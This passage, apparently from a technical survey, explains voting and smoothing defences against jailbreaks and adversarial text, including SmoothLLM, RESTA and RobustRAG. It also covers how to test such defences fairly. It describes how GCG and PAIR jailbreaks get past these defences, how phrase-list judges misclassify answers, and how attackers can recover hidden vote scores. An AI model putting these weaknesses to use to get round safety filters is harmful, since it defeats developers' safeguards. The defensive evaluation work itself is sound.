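The defences described so far choose from a fixed list of labels, so their votes are easy to count. A chatbot writes text, and two randomised copies of a prompt rarely produce exactly the same answer. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, point out that treating every possible answer as a class gives $T^L$ classes, where $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary and $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a maximum length of 100 give about $10^{450}$ classes.

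A defence can avoid this problem by combining the model's outputs on the copies one token at a time. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, so choosing the next token is an ordinary classification. The defence can either average these probabilities across the copies or count each copy's most likely token as one vote.

The defence can also take the vote after the model has written a full answer for every copy. A judge, usually a second model or a list of phrases, sorts the answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the defence counts the answers in each class. The text of the answers can't be averaged, but if the judge gives scores, the defence could average those.

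*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses averaging at the token level. Its system, RobustRAG, answers questions from retrieved documents, some of which may be malicious. It splits the documents into groups, runs the model on each group separately and adds up the next-token probabilities. If the totals for the top two tokens are too close, it can use the token the model would choose without any documents.

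### Three ways to combine the same five copies

In this example, an attacker has tampered with a request that a chatbot should refuse. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the chatbot's answer to each of five altered copies of the request, and the answer it would write from each copy alone.

| Copy | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "I" | "Unfortunately" | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
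| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | refuses |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | refuses |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | refuses |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | complies |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | complies |

Three of the five copies would refuse, so a majority vote on their finished answers gives a refusal. In a vote on the first token, "Sure" wins with two votes because the other three copies each choose a different token. All five copies must then continue from "Sure", including the three that would have refused. Averaging the first-token probabilities instead gives "Sorry" 0.38 and "Sure" 0.27, so the answer starts with a refusal.

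Token voting gives the wrong result here because the refusals start with different words, which splits the vote for refusing. It can also err towards refusing, if the responses that comply are the ones that start with different words. A judge avoids the split by putting all refusals in one class.

### SmoothLLM

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chatbot give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that some jailbreaks stop working if a few characters change. This is especially true of GCG, an attack that adds a nonsense string to the request. Their defence works as follows:

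1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer, and alters a percentage $q$ of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones or replace one continuous stretch.
2. The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge $J$ gives each answer $R_j$ a 1 if it is a jailbreak and a 0 if it is not.
3. The defence compares the share of jailbreak verdicts with a threshold $\gamma$:

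$$V=\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J(R_j)>\gamma\right].$$

4. It returns a randomly chosen answer whose verdict equals $V$.

The usual threshold is one half, and a tie counts as harmless. With ten copies, five jailbreak verdicts lead to a harmless answer and six to a harmful one. SmoothLLM has no refusal of its own to return instead, so if more than half the verdicts are jailbreak, the user receives one of the harmful answers.

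Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an altered copy gets a harmless answer. The defence succeeds if at least half of the answers are harmless. The same binomial formula gives the chance of this as for votes over purified images, except that a tie now counts as a success. To stop an attack 95% of the time, $\alpha$ must be 0.95 with one copy but only about 0.70 with ten. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) derives a general bound of this kind for defences that vote on finished answers.

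Even two copies greatly reduce GCG's success rate, because both answers must be harmful for the attack to succeed. With 10% of characters replaced, the rate fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on the chatbot Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, which rewords requests in ordinary language that remains understandable despite a few typing errors. With ten copies and 5% of characters altered, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 82% to 47%.

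These rates mostly measure how often prompts made for an undefended chatbot still work after being altered. Robey and colleagues also tested an attack designed against SmoothLLM and found it no stronger.

### The tilted threshold

Robey and colleagues also tried what they call a tilted majority vote, with a threshold of $\gamma=(N-1)/N$. With ten copies, the share of jailbreak verdicts must exceed 90%, so $V$ is 1 only if all ten answers are jailbreaks. If each copy has a 20% chance of a harmless answer, the ordinary vote is harmless about 3% of the time and the tilted vote 89%.

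They made a second change to improve the quality of ordinary answers. When $V$ is 0, the system returns the chatbot's answer to the original prompt. They report that the system then matched the undefended chatbot on an instruction-following test, while attacks succeeded about as often as before. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna went from 47% to 43%, and GCG's went from 1% to 0%.

The rule as printed could not have produced those attack results. A fragile jailbreak fails on most altered copies, so $V$ is 0 and the system answers the original prompt, where the jailbreak works. If $V$ is 1, the system also returns a harmful answer. GCG should therefore have succeeded about as often as it did without a defence, 58% of the time.

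The experiments presumably used a different rule. The system may have answered the original prompt only when every copy complied, and otherwise returned a refusal. This would fit both sets of results if the judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a "jailbreak". Under this rule, ordinary prompts would usually get the undefended chatbot's answer.

### RESTA

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) combines the copies at the token level. Its defence, RESTA, adds random noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. It changes the embeddings of the user's text but not those of the developer's instructions. One version only stretches or shrinks each embedding, which preserves its direction in case the direction carries the meaning.

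RESTA runs the chatbot on ten noisy copies of the prompt and takes the most probable next token from each. The token with the most votes is added to the answer, and all ten copies continue from it. After 20 tokens, RESTA drops the noisy copies, and the chatbot finishes the answer from the original prompt and those 20 tokens. Hase and colleagues reason that an answer that begins with a refusal will usually continue as one.

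The published algorithm takes a majority vote, although "token aggregation" in the method's full name could suggest averaging. The vote discards the probabilities, so it can split refusals, as in the example above. Hase and colleagues do not test an averaged version.

They compare RESTA with SmoothLLM, which they describe as returning a random answer from the majority set, and with a hybrid. The hybrid alters characters, as SmoothLLM does, but votes on the first 20 tokens, as RESTA does. They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares the answers with reference answers, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions such as a word count. The results for Vicuna were:

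| Attack and defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 94% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| GCG, hybrid | 44% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| GCG, RESTA with less noise | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| GCG, RESTA with more noise | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| PAIR, no defence | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| PAIR, hybrid | 63.4% | 46.1% | 32.3% |
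| PAIR, RESTA with more noise | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA has the better combination of robustness and quality, but the table does not show that voting on tokens is better than voting on answers. The hybrid let through far more GCG attacks than SmoothLLM did, and about as many PAIR attacks. The noise in the embeddings therefore seems to account for much of RESTA's robustness. The hybrid's better answers probably come partly from returning to the original prompt after 20 tokens, though its alterations also differed from SmoothLLM's.

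### Cost, quality and what the user sees

For a 500-token answer, SmoothLLM with ten copies generates about 5,000 tokens and then has to judge ten answers. RESTA generates about 680 because it uses ten copies only for the first 20 tokens. Both must also process the prompt at least ten times.

The waiting time depends on the hardware. Robey and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 with ten on an Nvidia A100, presumably because the card ran the copies together. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports much larger increases for SmoothLLM on Llama-3.1-8B, with latency and energy use both rising by more than 400%.

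SmoothLLM gives the user the model's complete answer to one randomised copy of the prompt, which is full of typing errors. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence. With a continuous run of 5% of the characters replaced, it scored 58.0% with two copies and 70.3% with 20. It isn't obvious why more copies help this much, since the vote is on whether the answers are jailbreaks, not whether they are correct.

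*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticises character changes for reducing quality too much. It keeps the vote on finished answers but alters the copies in ways that preserve their meaning.

RESTA shows the user an opening chosen by a vote across the copies, which may not match what the model would have written from any single copy. The chatbot can display this text as it generates it, whereas SmoothLLM must judge all the answers before displaying anything. Neither system shows the user how the vote split, though a user can usually tell a refusal from a compliant answer.

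### The judge becomes part of the defence

SmoothLLM can only be as good as the judge that decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. For GCG, Robey and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak if it contained none of the phrases on a list. The list for open models includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "Hello!". The one for closed models also includes "creativity" and "awesome coffee", so a harmful answer from a closed model would pass as harmless if it mentioned creativity.

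The opposite error occurred in their tests when the alterations were heavy. The chatbot often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols. That reply is harmless but contains no listed phrase, so the judge classified it as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues say this is why altering more characters sometimes raised the measured success rate when there were few copies.

Hase and colleagues say that SmoothLLM, unlike most similar defences, needs no second language model, which is true when the judge checks responses against a list of phrases. However, Robey and colleagues used the Llama Guard classifier as the judge for the PAIR attack and GPT-4 as the judge for two other attacks, and a model used as a judge also needs protecting.

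If the judge makes mistakes, the user can get a harmful answer even when the vote is right. Suppose three of ten answers are harmful and the judge misses each of them with probability 0.2. The vote always comes out as harmless, but SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer that the judge missed about 7% of the time.

Seferis and colleagues correct for the judge's mistakes. If $q$ is a lower bound on the share of copies judged harmless and $\varepsilon$ is the judge's error rate, the bound on the true share is

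$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $q=0.80$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the corrected bound is 0.833. It is higher than $q$ because errors that are equally common in both directions pull the measured share towards one half.

Real judges may miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones at different rates. When Hase and colleagues ran Llama Guard on the PAIR results for Vicuna, it missed 14 of 69 successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 9 of the 13 failed ones. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and a judge misses 20% of the harmful ones but never flags a harmless one. It then labels 56% of the answers harmless, so the vote comes out harmless although most of the answers are harmful.

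### Why the word-change certificates do not carry over

Adding a judge makes a chatbot a classifier with two classes, but that isn't enough for Zeng and colleagues' theorem about masked words, which relies on copies in which the mask hides everything the attacker changed. If SmoothLLM alters 10% of the characters, about 90 characters of a 100-character attack string survive in each copy, so practically no copy hides the whole string and the theorem could certify nothing. The theorem also requires texts of equal length, and GCG makes the prompt longer.

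SmoothLLM's own guarantee instead rests on an assumption about the attack, which is that it works if fewer than $k$ characters of the added string change and always fails otherwise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that success fades gradually. For GCG on Llama 2, with scattered characters replaced, they fitted the curve

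$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

Success is about 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%.

They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters of the attack string change. In their example, SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character attack string. With $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, at least about 93% of the copies should get a harmless answer. They suggest ten copies for the defence to succeed 95% of the time, but their formula gives more than 99% with two.

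The values of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ come from measurements of a particular attack and may differ for other attacks. Unlike a classifier's certificate, the guarantee therefore does not extend to untested attacks.

Seferis and colleagues obtain certificates of the usual kind, but only for chatbots that also accept images. They add Gaussian noise to the image, keep the text fixed and have a judge label the answers. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then applies to the judge's label, but not to the wording of the answer. With 100 copies, the certified radius was about half as large as with 10,000. The certificate does not cover changes to the text, and Seferis and colleagues call finding suitable noise for prompts an open problem.

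Certifying a vote on tokens is harder because changing one token alters the probabilities of all later ones, as *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out in work on tampered training data. RobustRAG deals with this by following every continuation an attacker could cause and taking the worst finished answer. On a set of questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certificate for 38%.

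That proof depends on each document entering only one group, so a malicious document can add at most 1 to any token's total. In SmoothLLM and RESTA, every copy starts from the attacker's whole prompt, so this limit doesn't apply.

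## How to test a voting defence fairly

Replacing averaging with voting in the text experiments changed both how the defence picks its label and what the attacker can see while searching. In a laboratory, an evaluator can separate these two changes by letting the attack follow one output and using another to decide whether the attack has succeeded.

### Two decisions and three kinds of feedback

The full test crosses two decision rules (average and vote) with three kinds of feedback (averaged scores, vote shares and the label alone). In every cell the attacker also learns when the deciding rule changes its label, and otherwise couldn't know when to stop. The results that Gietz and Kalita give for MaskPure, against TextFooler with 50 synonyms, fill three of the six cells:

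| Rule that decides | Attacker reads averaged scores | Attacker reads vote shares | Attacker reads the label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 53.5% | – | – |
| Vote | – | 69.3% | 84.0% |

Two cells in the same column differ only in the decision rule, and two cells in the same row differ only in the feedback. MaskPure's results allow one comparison within a row but none within a column, so they don't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

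The most useful missing test is one where the classifier decides by majority vote and the attacker sees the averaged scores. Moving from averaging to one-hot voting raises robust accuracy by 30.5 points, of which 14.7 come from hiding the vote shares. The missing test would show how much of the other 15.8 comes from better decisions and how much from hiding the averaged scores. If robust accuracy in that test were 55%, better decisions would account for 1.5 points and score hiding for 14.3. At 68%, the split would be 14.5 and 1.3. Accuracy could also fall below the 53.5% measured with averaging, because small changes spread over many copies can overturn a vote before they overturn an average. A search guided by the average may find texts that work better against the average than against the vote, as happened with summed logits on images, so the evaluator should also guide the search with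 other substitutes for the vote and keep the lowest result.

It is almost as important to test the case where the defence averages scores but the attacker sees only the label. A service can do this by averaging scores privately and returning only the winner. TextFooler would then get as little information as it gets from one-hot votes. If robust accuracy came out near 84%, voting would have contributed nothing to MaskPure's best result. A control that needs little compute is to run TextFooler on plain BERT, with no copies, and return only the label. BERT keeps 16.5% accuracy under attack when its scores are visible, and any gain over that would come from hiding the scores.

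Few real systems would decide by the average and publish vote shares, so the last missing cell is mainly a check on whether the effect of deciding by vote and the effect of hiding the averages add up. They do if seeing vote shares instead of averages lowers the attacker's result by as many points in the top row as in the bottom one. One number is then enough for each effect. If the drops differ, the benefit of voting depends on what the attacker sees, and readers need the whole table.

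The extra work is modest because the evaluator can compute the average and the votes from the same scored copies. In each of the first two columns, one search can fill both cells, because TextFooler follows the same path whichever rule decides the label. The evaluator can record when one rule's label flips and continue the search until the other's does. Only the label-only column needs separate runs.

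Using the same copies and search for both rules also reduces the role of chance. Suppose an attack on 1,000 texts succeeds against only the average on 40 and against only the vote on 20. The difference is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the two rules were tested in independent runs, with robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, too large to detect a two-point difference.

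### Does hiding the scores count as robustness?

One view is that, for many real services, a fair test shows the attacker only the classifier's final decision. Someone who posts on a website with an automatic filter learns only whether the post appeared, so a test that also reveals the vote share gives the attacker information they would never have. On this view, the 84.0% is the relevant figure, because the 53.5% assumes an attacker who can read the vote share.

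For this to be right, the service must return the label and nothing that tracks the score, such as a confidence level or a ranking. The attacker must also lack the model and any close copy of it, and a search designed to work from labels alone must fail within the number of queries the service allows. MaskPure's results don't show that such a search would fail, because TextFooler isn't designed to work from labels alone.

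Fresh randomness makes the first condition harder to meet than it looks. If the service makes 11 new copies for every query, an attacker can submit the same text repeatedly and count the wrong labels. A hundred submissions are enough to distinguish a true share of 0.7 for the right label (about 8% wrong labels) from one of 0.6 (about 25%). The attacker can therefore use the count as a rough score, at least for texts near a tie. When the share is 0.9, wrong labels occur only about three times in 10,000, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the count. A service that relies on hiding its scores should therefore give the same text the same answer every time.

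The opposing position is that the gain is an artefact of the test, because attackers can get the signal in other ways. For MaskPure, for example, Gietz and Kalita used a base classifier that anyone can download from the TextAttack library. Their gap-filling model is a public version of BERT that they trained further on public news items, and they put their code online. An attacker could rebuild the whole defence, read the averaged scores from the copy and send the real system only the finished text.

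Against a private model, this argument holds only if the attacker can train a similar model whose adversarial texts also fool the real one, or if a label-only search can succeed in a practical number of queries without distorting the text too much. The evidence on the first route is mixed. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes a defence that deletes random words from each copy and takes a vote, and tests it against two kinds of attack. In direct attacks, the attacker sees the defended model's confidence. In transfer attacks, the attacker fools an undefended classifier and then submits the same text to the defended one. The table gives robust accuracy on AG News, with 90% of the words masked or deleted.

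| Defence | TextFooler, direct | TextFooler, transferred | DeepWordBug, direct | DeepWordBug, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 48.5% | 90.8% | 47.7% | 82.8% |
| CERT-ED | 56.1% | 89.7% | 56.9% | 81.5% |

The transfer figures cover only texts on which the attack had fooled the undefended classifier, so they are not strictly comparable with the direct-attack figures. Still, the direct TextFooler attack lowered CERT-ED's accuracy by 36 points from its clean level, while the transferred attack lowered it by less than five. An attacker with only an ordinary classifier of the same type would do badly here.

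This is a weak form of transfer, though. TextFooler stops as soon as a text fools the undefended model, so many of these texts probably lie just beyond that model's decision boundary. The undefended model was also trained on complete texts, whereas CERT-ED's base classifier was trained on fragments. Attacking a rebuilt copy of the defence until most of its votes were wrong would produce much better test texts. However, Rusert and Srinivasan's defence did worse against texts made for the plain classifier than against texts made for the defence itself, so neither kind of attack can safely replace the other.

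The two positions can each be right about different services. But even where the first holds, it does not show that voting helps, because an averaging defence can hide its scores just as easily. The fair comparison for a label-only service is between the two cells in the right-hand column, one of which is empty. The 30.5-point gain compares a defence that hides its scores with one that publishes them.

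### What a report needs to include

Besides the decision rule and the feedback, a reader needs to know how many copies the defence used during the attack and how many it uses normally. CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies for an ordinary prediction but used only 100 per query under attack, to save time. Suppose there are two classes and the right one has a true vote share of 0.55. A vote over 100 copies gives the wrong label about 13% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 copies does so less than 0.1% of the time. The attack may therefore stop at a text that would almost never fool the system in normal use. Using fewer copies during the search is reasonable if the evaluator scores the final text with the full number.

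The report should also state whether each query gets fresh copies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends a check for defences that rely on randomness. The evaluator fixes one random choice and attacks the defence with that choice in place. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty and needs repair. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can bring the randomness back gradually and confirm that the success rate falls. With 11 fixed masks, the output has no random noise, so if TextFooler still fails against a one-hot vote, the flat output is the likely cause.

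A defence can use fixed copies without becoming weaker against a single submission. Lucas and colleagues attacked votes over noisy images with full access to the model, and found that fixed and fresh noise gave about the same robust accuracy with roughly five or more copies. They concluded that the robustness came from combining several predictions around the image, and that the noise's unpredictability added nothing.

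A query budget should be stated both as the number of inputs submitted and as the number of randomised copies classified. The limit that Li, Xu and colleagues set comes to 2,200 queries for a 44-word news item. With 100 copies per query, the base classifier runs 220,000 times. The first number matters to an attacker using someone else's service, and the second to one running a rebuilt version of the system on their own computer. The second attacker could screen candidate texts with ten copies each and use 100 only for the promising ones, trying many more texts in the same computing time.

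Time limits can badly distort the results. In the CERT-ED tests, each attack had ten minutes, and a timeout counted as a failed attack. On a set of satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, Clare, an attack that can insert, delete and replace words, ran out of time on every attempt against the two voting defences. Robust accuracy was therefore the same as clean accuracy, at 91.2% for RanMASK and 93.2% for CERT-ED, so these figures don't measure how hard either defence is to fool.

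A time limit also favours slow defences. CERT-ED answers about three times as fast as RanMASK, so the Clare attack made an average of 8,891 queries per news item against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK. RanMASK did better, 77.3% to 67.9%, and *CERT-ED* attributes this to the difference in queries.

The evaluator should classify the attack's final text again, perhaps 100 times with fresh randomised copies each time, and report how often it fools the vote. Texts on which the attack gave up should be tested the same way, since an attacker who can resubmit them may still succeed. A single pass or fail for each text doesn't show which successes were lucky or which failed texts would sometimes fool the vote. A worst-of-$N$ score alone would exaggerate the danger where the attacker has only one try.

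Results also depend on whether the evaluator generated new attacks for each defence or reused one set. Either choice can miss texts that would succeed, so the evaluator can test every version of the defence on the finished texts from all the runs, and count an input as lost if any of its texts reliably fools that version. Vote share and one-hot voting make the same decisions, so under this test MaskPure's 69.3% and 84.0% would become a single figure.

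Test results should include the sample size and margin of error, so that readers can tell which gaps are large enough to need explaining. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin is about seven percentage points with 200 texts and three with 1,000. Papers that report an attack success rate should also say what it is a percentage of. If a model has 62% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on 10% of the inputs it originally labelled correctly, its robust accuracy is about 56%, not 90%.

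### Three recent defences

Three voting defences from late 2025 and early 2026 show how far current practice is from this standard. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends CERT-ED to delete a larger share of the words in longer texts. *CluCERT* groups its synonym-swapped copies by meaning and counts only the largest group's votes. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents EnBecome, a defence for models that analyse programs. EnBecome misspells 90% of the programmer's variable and function names, then takes a vote over 100 copies.

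| | AdaptDel | CluCERT | EnBecome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the attacker saw | Not stated, probably vote shares | Not stated | Not stated |
| Copies under attack | 100 | Not stated | 100, also 1,000 |
| Copies in normal use | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fresh or fixed copies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Limit per input | 3,000 queries, two hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Final input scored repeatedly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
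| Attacks made for this defence | Yes | Not stated | Unclear |
| Error on attack results | 95% intervals | None | None |
| Vote-resistant attack | None | None | None |

AdaptDel has the fullest report. In it, Huang and colleagues say they largely follow the CERT-ED setup, in which direct attacks have access to the model's confidence. CERT-ED defines its score for a class as the share of copies that get that label, so the attacker probably saw vote shares. Huang and colleagues attacked 200 texts from each dataset and counted timeouts as failures. The limit of 3,000 queries was low for long texts, as the rule from Li, Xu and colleagues would allow about 11,500 for an average IMDB film review.

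On those reviews, AdaptDel scored 48.5% under TextFooler, CERT-ED 53.0% and RanMASK 43.0%. With 200 texts, AdaptDel's result is not clearly different from either of the others, and Huang and colleagues claim no advantage over CERT-ED. FreeLB, an adversarial training method that makes no copies, scored only 10.0% under TextFooler but beat AdaptDel under Clare, by 73.5% to 66.5%. The coarser output of a vote may explain some of AdaptDel's 38.5-point lead over FreeLB under TextFooler, but probably only a small part. That is because AdaptDel leaves only about 23 words in each copy of a long review, and heavy deletion tends to produce split votes that a search can follow.

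CluCERT has the opposite problem. It makes copies by swapping in synonyms, which changes the text only slightly, and discards those that stray in meaning. The vote should therefore be close to unanimous on most inputs, which is when vote shares are least informative to an attacker. TextBugger succeeded against CluCERT 29.8% of the time on AG News, compared with 34.4% against an earlier defence that has a language model refill masked words. CluCERT may really be harder to fool, or its votes may simply give an attacker less information. The crossed test would be more revealing for CluCERT than for the other two defences.

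It is also unclear how many copies CluCERT's attack tests used. The paper states settings of 2,000 texts per dataset and 1,000 copies per text. At 1,000 copies per query, ranking the words of 2,000 news items would have taken about 88 million runs of the chatbot Vicuna before the attack changed any words. The tests probably used fewer copies during the search, or reused texts made for another model.

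The main doubt about EnBecome is that its evaluation may have reused adversarial programs made for the undefended model. Han and colleagues report that EnBecome cut the average success rate of three attacks from 42.4% to 9.7% on a task where CodeBERT, a small code model, looks for defects in programs. They define the rate over a set of adversarial programs, one for each original, and do not say whether they made a new set by attacking the defended system. In a separate test with the attack ALERT, the success rate was 8.8% with 100 copies and 8.9% with both 1,000 and 10,000, as one would expect if the set was fixed and made for the undefended model. If the programs were reused, the 9.7% is a transfer result, and CERT-ED's figures show how much less effective transferred attacks can be than direct ones.

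A certificate would make the missing attacks less important, since it covers every attack within its limits. AdaptDel has one, and the work aimed to strengthen it. The certificates for CluCERT and EnBecome are doubtful. Both proofs adapt the argument for masked words, where a blank marker fully hides what the attacker wrote. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, and a misspelt name still contains part of the original, so an attacker's choice can influence copies that the proofs treat as unaffected. The evidence that these two defences are robust therefore comes from the attack tests.
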